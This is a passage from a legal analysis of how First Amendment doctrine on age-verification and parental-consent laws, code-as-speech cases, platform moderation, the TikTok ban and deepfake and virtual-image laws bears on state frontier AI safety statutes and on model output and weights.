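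Ohio's law is also easy to evade. A parent can consent in any of five ways, including signing a form, using a credit card and calling a staffed toll-free number, and a site has little way of knowing whether a caller is really the parent. The law does not require sites to check ages, and the state's lawyer called it "a self-reporting statute." A 13-year-old can therefore open an account without a parent's consent by entering a false birth date.

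Stricter laws also burden adults, because a site can't tell who is under 16 unless it checks everyone. Georgia's law requires "commercially reasonable" age checks and parental consent for users under 16, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Amy Totenberg blocked it in June 2025, finding that it would restrict minors and discourage anonymous speech online. Florida's law goes further, barring children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with "addictive features" even with parental consent, and requiring consent at 14 and 15, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

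### Violent video games and parental consent

The leading case on parental consent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. The law carried fines of up to $1,000, but parents could still buy the games for their children. California argued that states should be able to keep violent material from minors, as they can with some sexual material that adults have a right to see. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, rejected this argument. He wrote that the country had no tradition of shielding children from violent stories, and cited the gore in Grimms' fairy tales. Two other justices would have struck the law down only because it was too vague.

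Minors therefore had a right to the games, and California had to satisfy strict scrutiny. It had no proof that the games caused harm, because its studies showed at best a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Other violent media seemed to have similar effects. The law was also a poor fit for its purpose. A child could still get a supposedly dangerous game from any parent, aunt or uncle willing to buy it, while children whose parents saw no harm in the games could not buy them on their own. Scalia doubted that a state may punish companies for speaking to children "just in case their parents disapprove."

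Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the people who wrote the First Amendment would not have recognized a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Fourteen years later, he wrote the Court's opinion on age checks.

### The reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

A trial judge blocked H.B. 1181 in August 2023, the day before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit lifted the block on age checks, holding that the law needed only a rational basis. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the age checks 6–3, but under a stricter test than the Fifth Circuit had used.

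Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), states have been free to keep minors from sexual material that would be obscene if judged by its effect on them. Thomas began with this point, which nobody seriously disputed, and reasoned that the power must include the ordinary means of enforcing it, because an age limit that nobody checks has little effect. Shops already ask for proof of age before selling alcohol, tobacco or lottery tickets, and states had long required it for sexual magazines. In his view, adults therefore have a right to see the material but not to avoid proving their age first. He treated the burden on adults as only a side effect of keeping out minors, who have no right to the material.

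Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that burdens protected speech only incidentally. Thomas rejected rational-basis review because adults' rights were involved, and he rejected strict scrutiny because it would endanger even the familiar age checks in shops. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas had an important interest in protecting children and did not have to show that its method was the least restrictive. The argument that filtering software was a less restrictive alternative, which had defeated COPA, therefore carried almost no weight.

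Thomas distinguished Texas's law from COPA, to which the Court had applied strict scrutiny. He read COPA and the CDA as laws that in effect banned material adults had a right to see and offered age checks only as a defense. Texas's law allowed publication as long as the site checked ages. He also warned against applying decisions from the internet's early years too broadly now that nearly all teenagers have smartphones.

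Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, thought the two kinds of law were practically the same, because a publisher could avoid liability under either one by checking ages. Both laws picked out speech by its content and made adults identify themselves to read it, and the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws four times. She argued that handing identification to a pornography site deters people much more than showing a card to a shop clerk, because the site might keep or leak a record of what they wanted to see. She accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest and did not think Texas was bound to lose, but she would have asked the lower courts whether any other method would work as well with less harm to adults.

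Kagan has the better reading of the precedents, but the two laws do differ. A publisher charged under COPA had to prove its defense at a criminal trial, whereas Texas must prove in a civil case that a site failed to check visitors' ages. The majority's reasoning is also narrower than its result suggests, because it depends on minors having no right to see the material, which California could not show in *Brown*.

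### The order on Mississippi's law

Minors can lawfully read most social media posts, so trial judges generally followed *Brown* when states extended age checks to social media. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin*, Brooks (2025) permanently blocked Arkansas's age-verification law in March, although he accepted that unrestricted access to social media can harm minors.

In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit threw out the first injunction against Mississippi's law, and the trial judge then issued a new one. In July the Fifth Circuit suspended the new injunction without explanation, as AEI noted. NetChoice made an emergency request to the Supreme Court, which denied it, also without explanation, on August 14, 2025, in *NetChoice v. Fitch*.

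Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, thought enforcement would "likely violate" the rights of NetChoice's members under the Court's precedents, and he noted that several other trial judges had blocked similar laws. But he agreed to leave the law in force because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it, an exception to the usual pattern in speech cases. Because the other justices gave no reasons, the order shows little about whether they think consent laws are constitutional, but it does show that a company with a strong First Amendment claim may have to obey a law for years while it litigates.

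### *NetChoice v. Yost*

On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, issued the most detailed appellate ruling on parental consent. A trial judge had permanently blocked Ohio's law in April 2025. The appeals court reversed him and ordered judgment for the state. Judges Eric Clay and Alice Batchelder formed the majority but disagreed about most of the reasons, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented.

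| Issue | Clay | Batchelder | Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can NetChoice assert minors' rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the facial speech challenge succeed? | No, because the law is valid | No, because NetChoice's evidence was too thin | Yes |
| Which test applies? | Strict scrutiny | Not decided, but she doubted strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Does the law pass it? | Yes | Not decided | No |
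| Is the law too vague? | No | No | Not decided |

Ohio won because Judges Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights and had proved neither its speech claim nor its vagueness claim. Clay and Ritz agreed that strict scrutiny applied, but Ritz dissented, so later panels will probably not treat that as a holding. Only Clay concluded that a parental-consent law can survive strict scrutiny.

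**Standing.** The parties agreed that NetChoice could sue on behalf of its member companies but disputed whether it could also assert the rights of children who use the members' sites. A litigant can normally assert only its own rights, but courts make an exception when it has a close relationship with people who would have trouble suing for themselves. They apply this exception generously in free speech cases.

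Clay thought the platforms were poor representatives because they earn money from the hours children spend online, which Ohio wanted to reduce. A well-informed child might not want the law struck down. Batchelder saw the law as consumer protection and thought a seller cannot speak for its buyers in a dispute over a law meant to protect them from the seller. She also noted that minors in Texas had themselves challenged a similar statute.

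Ritz responded by citing *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer. Like the platforms, the vendor profited from its customers, and its product harmed them. Clay replied that a shop sale is brief, while a social network makes a lasting and lopsided contract with a child and then tries to hold the child's attention. It is hard to see why this difference should affect who may raise a constitutional claim. Clay said he did not expect the same result where the interests of the platform and the speaker were better aligned.

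Without the minors' rights, NetChoice had to rely on the platforms' own right to choose and arrange what they show. Batchelder thought that right might protect a curated feed but not a private messaging service, so the law might be valid for some services but not others. Because this was a facial challenge, *Moody* required NetChoice to set out the law's full range of applications, and it had not done so. Both sides had agreed to skip discovery and expert testimony, and when the trial judge asked after *Moody* whether to reopen the evidence, NetChoice said the existing record was enough.

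Clay did not think the court had to sort through the law's applications, because NetChoice had not shown him an unconstitutional one. Ritz also thought sorting was unnecessary, but because every covered site had the same duty to turn away children who lacked parental consent, so the law raised the same problem everywhere. The Ninth Circuit used the same argument for California's reporting duties, but Ritz's argument works only if a court is willing to consider the children's rights.

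**Scrutiny.** Ohio argued that its law regulated contracts and should get rational-basis review. Clay and Ritz rejected this because a law aimed at contracts can still burden speech. They thought the law was content-based because of features that better drafting could have avoided. Officials could consider a site's subject matter, music, animated characters and celebrities when deciding whether it could expect child visitors. The law also favored news over other subjects by exempting comment sections on "established and widely recognized" news outlets.

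**Tailoring.** Clay distinguished *Brown* because Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of using social media, not to keep particular ideas from children, and because it had better evidence than California. A survey in the record followed 6,595 adolescents and found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. A study of Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges, also in the record, linked its arrival to a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety. Clay thought that telling parents about existing controls would not be enough, because parents often don't know which platforms their children have joined. A consent rule would at least tell them, and he called it "a marginal burden."

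Ritz replied that the law requires parents to consent only once. After that, they need not supervise their children, and the site need not check with them again. He could not see how one signature would prevent poor sleep, bullying or addiction. The consent requirement does too little if the sites are as dangerous as Ohio thinks, and too much if some covered sites are harmless. Ohio could instead have banned the specific contract terms it objected to.

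Ritz has the stronger argument. In *Brown* the Court assumed that violent games were a serious problem and still rejected the consent rule, so better evidence of harm does not overcome the Court's objection to the remedy. Ohio's evidence was also less direct than it looked, because the Facebook study was about college students, not children under 16, and Batchelder acknowledged that most of the research was correlational and its results mixed. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) criticized Clay for not requiring the direct causal link that *Brown* demanded.

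The trial judge had also found the law too vague, because companies could not predict how officials would weigh its eleven optional factors. Clay agreed that some sites might be unsure whether the law covered them, but he held that a law is invalid on its face only if it is vague in all its applications. He found that NetChoice's members had little reason for doubt, since Goodreads hosts discussions among teenage readers, and TikTok and YouTube run services for children under 13. He also applied a somewhat more relaxed standard because the law carried only civil penalties. Batchelder thought the factors did not matter, since ordinary people understand the phrase "targets children." She doubted that Clay's all-applications rule was still good law.

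### The division among appeals courts

The Sixth Circuit's ruling on standing conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit vacated the first injunction against Mississippi's law but still allowed NetChoice to assert the rights of its members' users. It took the usual view that a company may defend its customers' access to its services, while the Sixth Circuit asked whether the companies and users in its case wanted the same thing. The Fifth Circuit's approach lets a trade association bring the strongest speech claim on behalf of users who are unlikely to sue, whereas the Sixth Circuit's requires a teenager who is willing to be a plaintiff.

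The Eleventh Circuit reached results like the Sixth's on different grounds. In November 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny and voted two to one to let Florida enforce its law during the appeal. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote that the state would probably show that its law served a substantial interest "that would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation." Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that the law prevents many minors from speaking online at all. The court later reversed the Florida injunction outright, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. On October 15, 2026, it lifted the Georgia injunction too. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reported that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win. Georgia had also argued in its Attorney General's brief that NetChoice lacked standing.

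If the Eleventh Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to Florida's law, as Rosenbaum wanted, the state would have had to confront *Brown* directly. When NetChoice (2026) defended an injunction against Louisiana's consent law in the Fifth Circuit in May 2026, it therefore argued at length that the definition of a "social media company" was content-based. It added that the consent requirement would fail any form of heightened scrutiny.

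Trial judges in Virginia and Louisiana still ruled for NetChoice after *Paxton*, and Calvert called the Ohio ruling an unusual setback for a group that had "won a similar battle in June." MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused on August 5 to reconsider its decision. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice was still preparing its petition to the Supreme Court in late October, so the justices had not yet decided whether to hear the Ohio case. They have a good reason to take it, since the courts disagree about both standing and the level of scrutiny.

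Some critics blame *Paxton* for the states' recent success. In Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, a collection of posts from the technology site Techdirt, Masnick argued that internet companies were wrong to stay out of *Paxton*, a pornography case, because its logic was bound to spread. The Ohio opinions support this only weakly. Clay cited *Paxton* to define strict scrutiny and to reject Ohio's request for rational-basis review, but neither judge in the majority relied on its reasoning about age checks.

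### Texas's app-store law

The Texas App Store Accountability Act applies to every kind of app, including news and educational ones. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked it, comparing it to a law requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission for each book a minor wanted to buy. A Fifth Circuit panel suspended his ruling in June 2026. An industry association and a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, then asked the Supreme Court to reinstate Pitman's ruling.

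Justice Samuel Alito refused both requests on July 6, in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). An unexplained order from a single justice is even weaker evidence than the Mississippi order. The case is still useful on standing, because the plaintiffs included a student group that could speak for young users directly, and it did not get emergency relief either.

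The Fifth Circuit's reasoning may matter more. According to MLex's *Georgia says state social media parental consent law bolstered by Texas win* (2026), Georgia's attorney general quoted it, apparently from this case, to support his appeal. He told the Eleventh Circuit that the Texas statute "may not regulate speech at all" because it does not target any substantive content. If courts accepted that view, a state could avoid close scrutiny by regulating a transaction, such as a download or a contract, through which people reach speech. Judge Clay rejected nearly the same argument, although he upheld Ohio's law.

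### What carries over to AI statutes

Judges have become more willing to defer to legislatures on technology, which should help states defend frontier statutes. *Paxton* helps them mainly through its reasoning. Justice Thomas avoided strict scrutiny partly because it would have threatened rules that nobody questioned. A state could similarly argue that applying strict scrutiny to AI safety reporting laws would endanger the laws that require reports from drug makers and chemical plants. This argument would be stronger for confidential incident reports, which resemble many reports already required, than for published plans to prevent disasters that have never happened.

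Clay's relaxed approach to evidence would help AI statutes less. He relied on a rule that a state needs more proof when its concern is novel or implausible, and he thought the link between social media and children's health was "neither novel nor implausible." Catastrophic harm from AI is a newer concern, and no state can offer survey data on its victims. Legislators would have to rely on tests of what models can do, incidents that fell short of disaster, and expert forecasts.

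The stricter view of standing would limit a developer's arguments more than its ability to sue. A company can always object that a law forces it to publish something, because the right not to be forced is its own. But under the Sixth Circuit's approach, it might be unable to argue that a safety rule meant to protect users also deprives them of information a model would have given them. The ruling does not bind the courts that would hear challenges to the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Batchelder also questioned whether trade associations should be able to sue for their members at all, although she followed the precedents that allow it.

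The vagueness ruling is a better guide. A large developer that a frontier statute plainly covers would struggle to win a vagueness challenge by pointing to smaller companies that can't tell whether they are covered. It would need to show that the duties themselves are unclear.

States may keep some material from minors that adults can see, and they have long limited the contracts minors can make. Every ruling for a state in this line of cases depended on that extra authority or on the state's interest in protecting children. A frontier AI statute regulates large companies to protect the general public, so a state defending one can't rely on either.

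The duties also differ, but H.B. 1181 originally included one that resembled a duty to publish. It required pornography sites to display health warnings, including one that pornography is potentially addictive. In the same 2024 ruling that allowed the age checks, the Fifth Circuit kept the warning requirement blocked because it compelled speech on a disputed question. Texas did not ask the Supreme Court to review that part of the ruling.

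## When regulating software, feeds or platforms counts as regulating speech

Ohio argued that its parental-consent law regulated contracts, not speech. This is the most useful argument a government can make in a First Amendment case, because a court that accepts it applies only rational-basis review. States defending frontier AI statutes will similarly argue that requirements to test models or guard their weights regulate industrial safety. Developers can answer that a model is software that produces language, and that appeals courts have treated some software as speech since 1999.

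The First Amendment can cover an activity without protecting it. It covers an activity that is expressive enough for a court to review a law burdening it, and protects the activity if the law fails that review. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that burning a draft card could be expressive but upheld the ban on destroying the cards, because the government needed them for reasons unrelated to the protest. The test from that case is a form of intermediate scrutiny. A developer that persuades a court that its model is expressive may therefore still lose its challenge to an AI statute.

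### Encryption code and permission to publish

In the 1990s the federal government controlled the export of encryption software, fearing that foreign targets would use it to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the human-readable text of the program, filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to export the code, an English version of its instructions, and even his academic paper about it. The department dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. Posting the code online counted as exporting it unless he kept foreigners from accessing it. Under later Commerce Department rules, printed source code needed no license, but the same text on a floppy disk did.

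In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, because prose is too imprecise. The government argued that it was controlling only what the code could do, but Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and that people write it partly for other people to read. She also refused to let "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have.

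The license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that the government could stop the speech before anyone heard it. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterward because applicants censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office, and an official can suppress a view without explaining why. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, allows such a scheme only if the censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court can review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unlawful. The export rules set a 90-day limit, but it did not apply if officials referred an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a judge. The rules also gave officials almost no criteria beyond national security and foreign policy.

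Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded encryption code as a building tool that professors occasionally discuss, and he pointed out that the rules also covered encryption hardware. He compared the rules to building permits, which a city may require even for a newspaper's new printing plant because they are too blunt an instrument for censorship.

*Bernstein* has little formal authority today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the dispute then became moot. Even in that opinion, Fletcher stressed that much software "surely" isn't expressive.

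Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules so he could post encryption code to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. They thought courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, not when deciding whether the code is protected. They accepted that national security could outweigh the speech if the government showed that the danger was real. The Commerce Department had meanwhile relaxed its rules, so the panel sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

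### Regulating what code does

*Corley* is probably the most useful of the code cases for predicting what courts will do with AI, and it binds federal trial courts in New York. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs so that people could copy the films. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned trafficking in such tools, and a trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop linking to other copies.

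In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted much of Corley's premise. The judges reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a program can teach a programmer something. But they rejected his comparison of code to a recipe, because a cook has to read a recipe, understand it and decide to act, whereas DeCSS worked at a click. The program was both a text and a tool, and Congress had banned it because of what it unlocked. A ban on skeleton keys would likewise not become a speech law just because some of the keys had slogans engraved on them.

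The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order. Congress could have punished only the people who copied films, but that alternative did not invalidate the ban, whereas the availability of filters later led courts to block COPA. The judges also agreed with the trial court that the usual remedy of finding and stopping the wrongdoer fails when a program can spread around the world in a moment and every recipient can pass on a perfect copy. That remedy fails for published model weights for the same reason.

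A year before *Corley*, the Second Circuit ruled in *CFTC v. Vartuli* on software that told its users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers urged customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing." The court allowed the government to make the sellers register as trading advisers, because instructions that people follow mechanically are not speech in the constitutional sense, even when they consist of words. Under *Corley*, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, a program's messages to its users sometimes are, and code that one programmer shares with another generally is. When an AI agent operates a computer by itself, its output mostly fits the first category.

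The Third Circuit's February 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* is even more favorable to regulators. Defense Distributed publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who lack a manufacturer's license, and the company argued that all computer code is speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the court, rejected that argument. Kicking someone in the shins communicates an idea, she wrote, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it, an example she took from the law professor Orin Kerr.

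In the Third Circuit, anyone challenging a law that burdens a particular use of code must now show that this use communicates ideas. Judges consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it conveys. The trial judge had told Defense Distributed which facts to add to its complaint, but the company declined, and it lost without the court applying any level of scrutiny.

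This conflicts with *Junger*, in which source code's capacity to convey ideas was enough. In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more." New Jersey had waived its right to respond, but the Court ordered a response by October 26, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site. A single justice can make such a request. If the Court takes the case, its ruling could settle whether model weights get any First Amendment review.

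### Moderation and feeds

A platform's speech consists mostly of choosing and arranging what other people say. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws limiting that choice, after conservatives complained that platforms were silencing them. Texas forbade large platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, a ban that covered demoting or labeling a post as well as removing it. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law blocked. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation was "not speech."

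Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* faulted both appeals courts' handling of the facial challenges and explained where the Fifth Circuit had gone wrong about speech. The Court had earlier held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organizers admit a group whose message they did not want. Kagan concluded from these cases that anyone who compiles other people's speech into their own expressive product has a right to decide what to include. Platforms exercise that right when they apply their own rules to a main feed such as Facebook's, even though they exclude only a small share of posts. Texas said its law was meant to create a better balance of viewpoints, but Kagan considered that aim illegitimate, so the law would have failed even intermediate scrutiny.

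The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, with no content standards behind them. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* therefore reads the decision as protecting little more than a platform's enforcement of its own guidelines. That reading suits EPIC, which backs platform regulation, but several justices had similar doubts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion, without answering, whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what counts as hateful.

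California's SB 976 (2024) falls within this gap. It requires a parent's consent before platforms show minors an "addictive feed," meaning one that selects posts by tracking the user's behavior. NetChoice sued on behalf of its members, and in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let the state enforce most of the law in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* quotes the panel as writing that the Supreme Court had "left open the outer limits" of which feeds are expressive. The panel treated whether a feed is expressive as a question of fact about each algorithm, and found that NetChoice had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed the valid ones.

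Under the same reasoning, NetChoice lacked standing to bring its members' as-applied claims about feeds. An association can sue for its members only if they do not have to take part individually. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explains that the court would have had to examine each member's algorithm. Meta, Google and TikTok responded by filing their own suits in November 2025.

NetChoice did win on a provision that made platforms hide like counts from minors by default, because the panel thought the rule suppressed information based on its content. The panel was much more lenient toward a rule about how a feed works. A court could likewise uphold a frontier statute's safety-testing requirement but block a public warning whose wording the statute dictates.

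### Ownership and national security

The TikTok case shows that a law can close a forum for speech used by about 170 million Americans and survive in court. In April 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute or host the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* two days before the deadline.

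The justices doubted that a rule about who owns a company directly regulates expression, but they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They then found the law content-neutral because Congress had worried that China could collect sensitive data on users and their contacts, whatever the videos were about. The law passed intermediate scrutiny partly because the Court gave weight to the government's judgment about a foreign threat. Congress had also worried that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. That reason concerns content, but the Court avoided relying on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

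Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment clearly applied to the TikTok law. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought it would pass even strict scrutiny. The Court warned that its ruling was narrow because of TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary.

The case is a good precedent for defending duties to protect model weights from theft by foreign governments. It is a weaker precedent for state laws, because the justices deferred to Congress and the president on national security, which is not a state legislature's responsibility. It is weaker still for a rule meant to change what a model tells its users, because the Court was careful not to endorse that kind of justification.

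### Chatbot output and model weights

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech its users had a right to receive. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused in May 2025. She let the company rely on its users' rights, which the Sixth Circuit later refused to allow in the Ohio case. But she was not ready at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a model should count. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

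*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) makes the leading argument for protecting AI output as speech. It argues that a developer expresses views by shaping how its model answers, that users have a right to receive information, and that users also speak through the text they produce with the model. It does not claim that the model itself has rights. The argument from users is the strongest. A law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor would be outrageous, and it would be odd if nobody could challenge it under the First Amendment.

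Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. The writer of a video game puts particular ideas into it, which is why the games in *Brown* were speech. A large language model can say nearly anything, including things that neither its developer nor its user has thought or would endorse, so he argues that no person is speaking when it answers. He worries that treating its answers as protected speech would expose laws against AI-assisted terrorism to strict scrutiny. His argument is weaker for answers the developer trained the model to give, such as a refusal to take sides on abortion, than for answers that surprise the developer.

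xAI applied the argument about developers to the making of the model itself. In its suit against the original Colorado act, it maintained that building a model is an expressive act, a claim that no judge ruled on. On this theory a developer that selects training data and tunes a model's answers resembles the editors in *Moody*. The theory had some force in that case because the Colorado act required developers to guard against "algorithmic discrimination," which could mean changing what a model says about groups of people. It would have much less force against a duty to test whether the model can help to make a nerve agent.

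Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads the way Bernstein's colleagues read Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that publishing them is mostly a way of distributing a working tool. The best reply is that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that *Corley* extended coverage even to code that only experts can follow. A university laboratory that posted a small model for other researchers would have a decent claim, but a company that posted a frontier model for millions to run would be closer to Corley's position when he posted his DVD program.

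### Whether a safety duty regulates conduct

States have a simple argument that safety duties regulate conduct. A fire code can apply to a newspaper's printing plant without being a press law. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution. It applied no First Amendment scrutiny because the activity that triggered the closure had nothing to do with books. The frontier statutes pick out developers mainly by how much computing power they use. A duty to guard a model's weights would be the same whatever the model wrote, and a developer that keeps its weights secret isn't communicating anything through them, so that duty should be the safest from a speech challenge.

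Developers can answer that governments sometimes attack speech through the materials used to produce it. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because it singled out the press, and then a handful of publishers within it. Frontier statutes also single out a handful of companies, whose products generate text. But those products also write software and operate computers, and legislatures can say they chose the largest developers because the most capable models are the most dangerous. A court would probably accept that explanation unless the legislative record showed that legislators were angry about a chatbot's politics.

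A more serious objection is that a safety duty may be written as a rule about conduct but regulate words in practice. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The state argued that the therapy was professional conduct, and it lost at the Supreme Court in March 2026. According to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), Justice Gorsuch wrote for eight justices that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on its content and viewpoint. A rule that a model must not explain how to culture a pathogen likewise depends on what the model's words mean. A state could reply that courts have refused to protect some instructions for crimes, including directions for building an explosive. But courts have protected other such instructions, and *Chiles* will make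 judges suspicious when a state labels speech as conduct.

Whether the frontier statutes count as regulating speech depends on how directly they regulate a model's output. A duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks lets the developer choose among vetting customers, monitoring use, restricting access and training the model to refuse. A statute that listed forbidden answers would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In doubtful cases, a court could follow *TikTok* by assuming that the First Amendment applies and upholding the duty under intermediate scrutiny. This is the most likely approach to rules on testing and training, and it would require the state to produce some evidence of the danger.

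A duty tied to release is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, though the Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe ones. A government defending a licensing rule would compare it to drug approval and cite *Vartuli* on registration. The developer would cite *Bernstein*, since a license to release weights to the public is a license to publish. The drug comparison is stronger for a model that customers reach only through the company's servers, because the company is then selling a service without publishing its code.

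The argument from *Bernstein* is strong enough for openly published weights that the federal government itself has been careful. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export controls on the weights of the most advanced models exempted models whose weights were already public, and the department dropped the whole rule in May before companies had to comply. A legislature that wanted a licensing rule could reduce the legal risk with the *Freedman* safeguards, all of which the encryption rules lacked: a short deadline, written technical criteria, and a duty on the agency to go to court if it wants to stop a release.

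## Deepfake laws

Deepfake laws regulate speech, since a fake video communicates as much as a real one. A state therefore can't defend them as rules about conduct, and judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The outcome has depended mostly on the harm the law addresses. Courts have struck down laws against fakes that might mislead voters and upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. More than half the states have passed election deepfake laws, according to a Public Citizen count that The Washington Times (2026) reported.

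### Computer-generated images of children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban child pornography even when it isn't obscene, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to images made without any child. One provision covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images and films in which adults played teenagers. Another covered material advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor in such conduct. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade association that later sued over Texas's age checks, challenged the law.

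In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down both provisions. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that *Ferber* rested on the abuse involved in making the images, whereas the new law banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production." The government argued that pedophiles might use virtual images to seduce children, and that people caught with real photographs could claim that a computer had made them. Kennedy answered that the link between the images and any later crime was too remote, and that the government may not ban lawful speech in order to catch unlawful speech. The law also applied regardless of artistic value, so it could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

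The challengers did not contest a ban on "morphing," or altering an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual. Kennedy observed that morphed images harm the real children they show and are therefore closer to the material in *Ferber*.

In the PROTECT Act of 2003, Congress replaced the law's "appears to be" language with a definition limited to computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Defendants could now escape most charges, including possession, by proving that no actual minor was involved. The defense in the 1996 law had not covered possession or wholly virtual images.

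Congress also deleted the "conveys the impression" provision, under which a person could be guilty of possessing a harmless film because someone else had advertised it as child pornography. It replaced the provision with an offense that covers anyone who knowingly advertises, promotes, presents, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make others believe, that the material shows an actual minor in sexually explicit conduct or is an obscene depiction of a minor in such conduct.

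The Supreme Court upheld the new offense 7–2 in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Michael Williams had offered in an internet chat room to trade sexual pictures of his young daughter. Justice Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to give or receive illegal material, even if the person making the offer has none, just as it does not protect an offer to sell drugs that turn out to be fake. Justice Souter dissented, arguing that prosecutors could now punish people for proposals about images that the 2002 decision protected. The Court did not rule on the "indistinguishable" definition, so *Williams* shows only that Congress could punish proposals for illegal transactions.

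### California's two election laws

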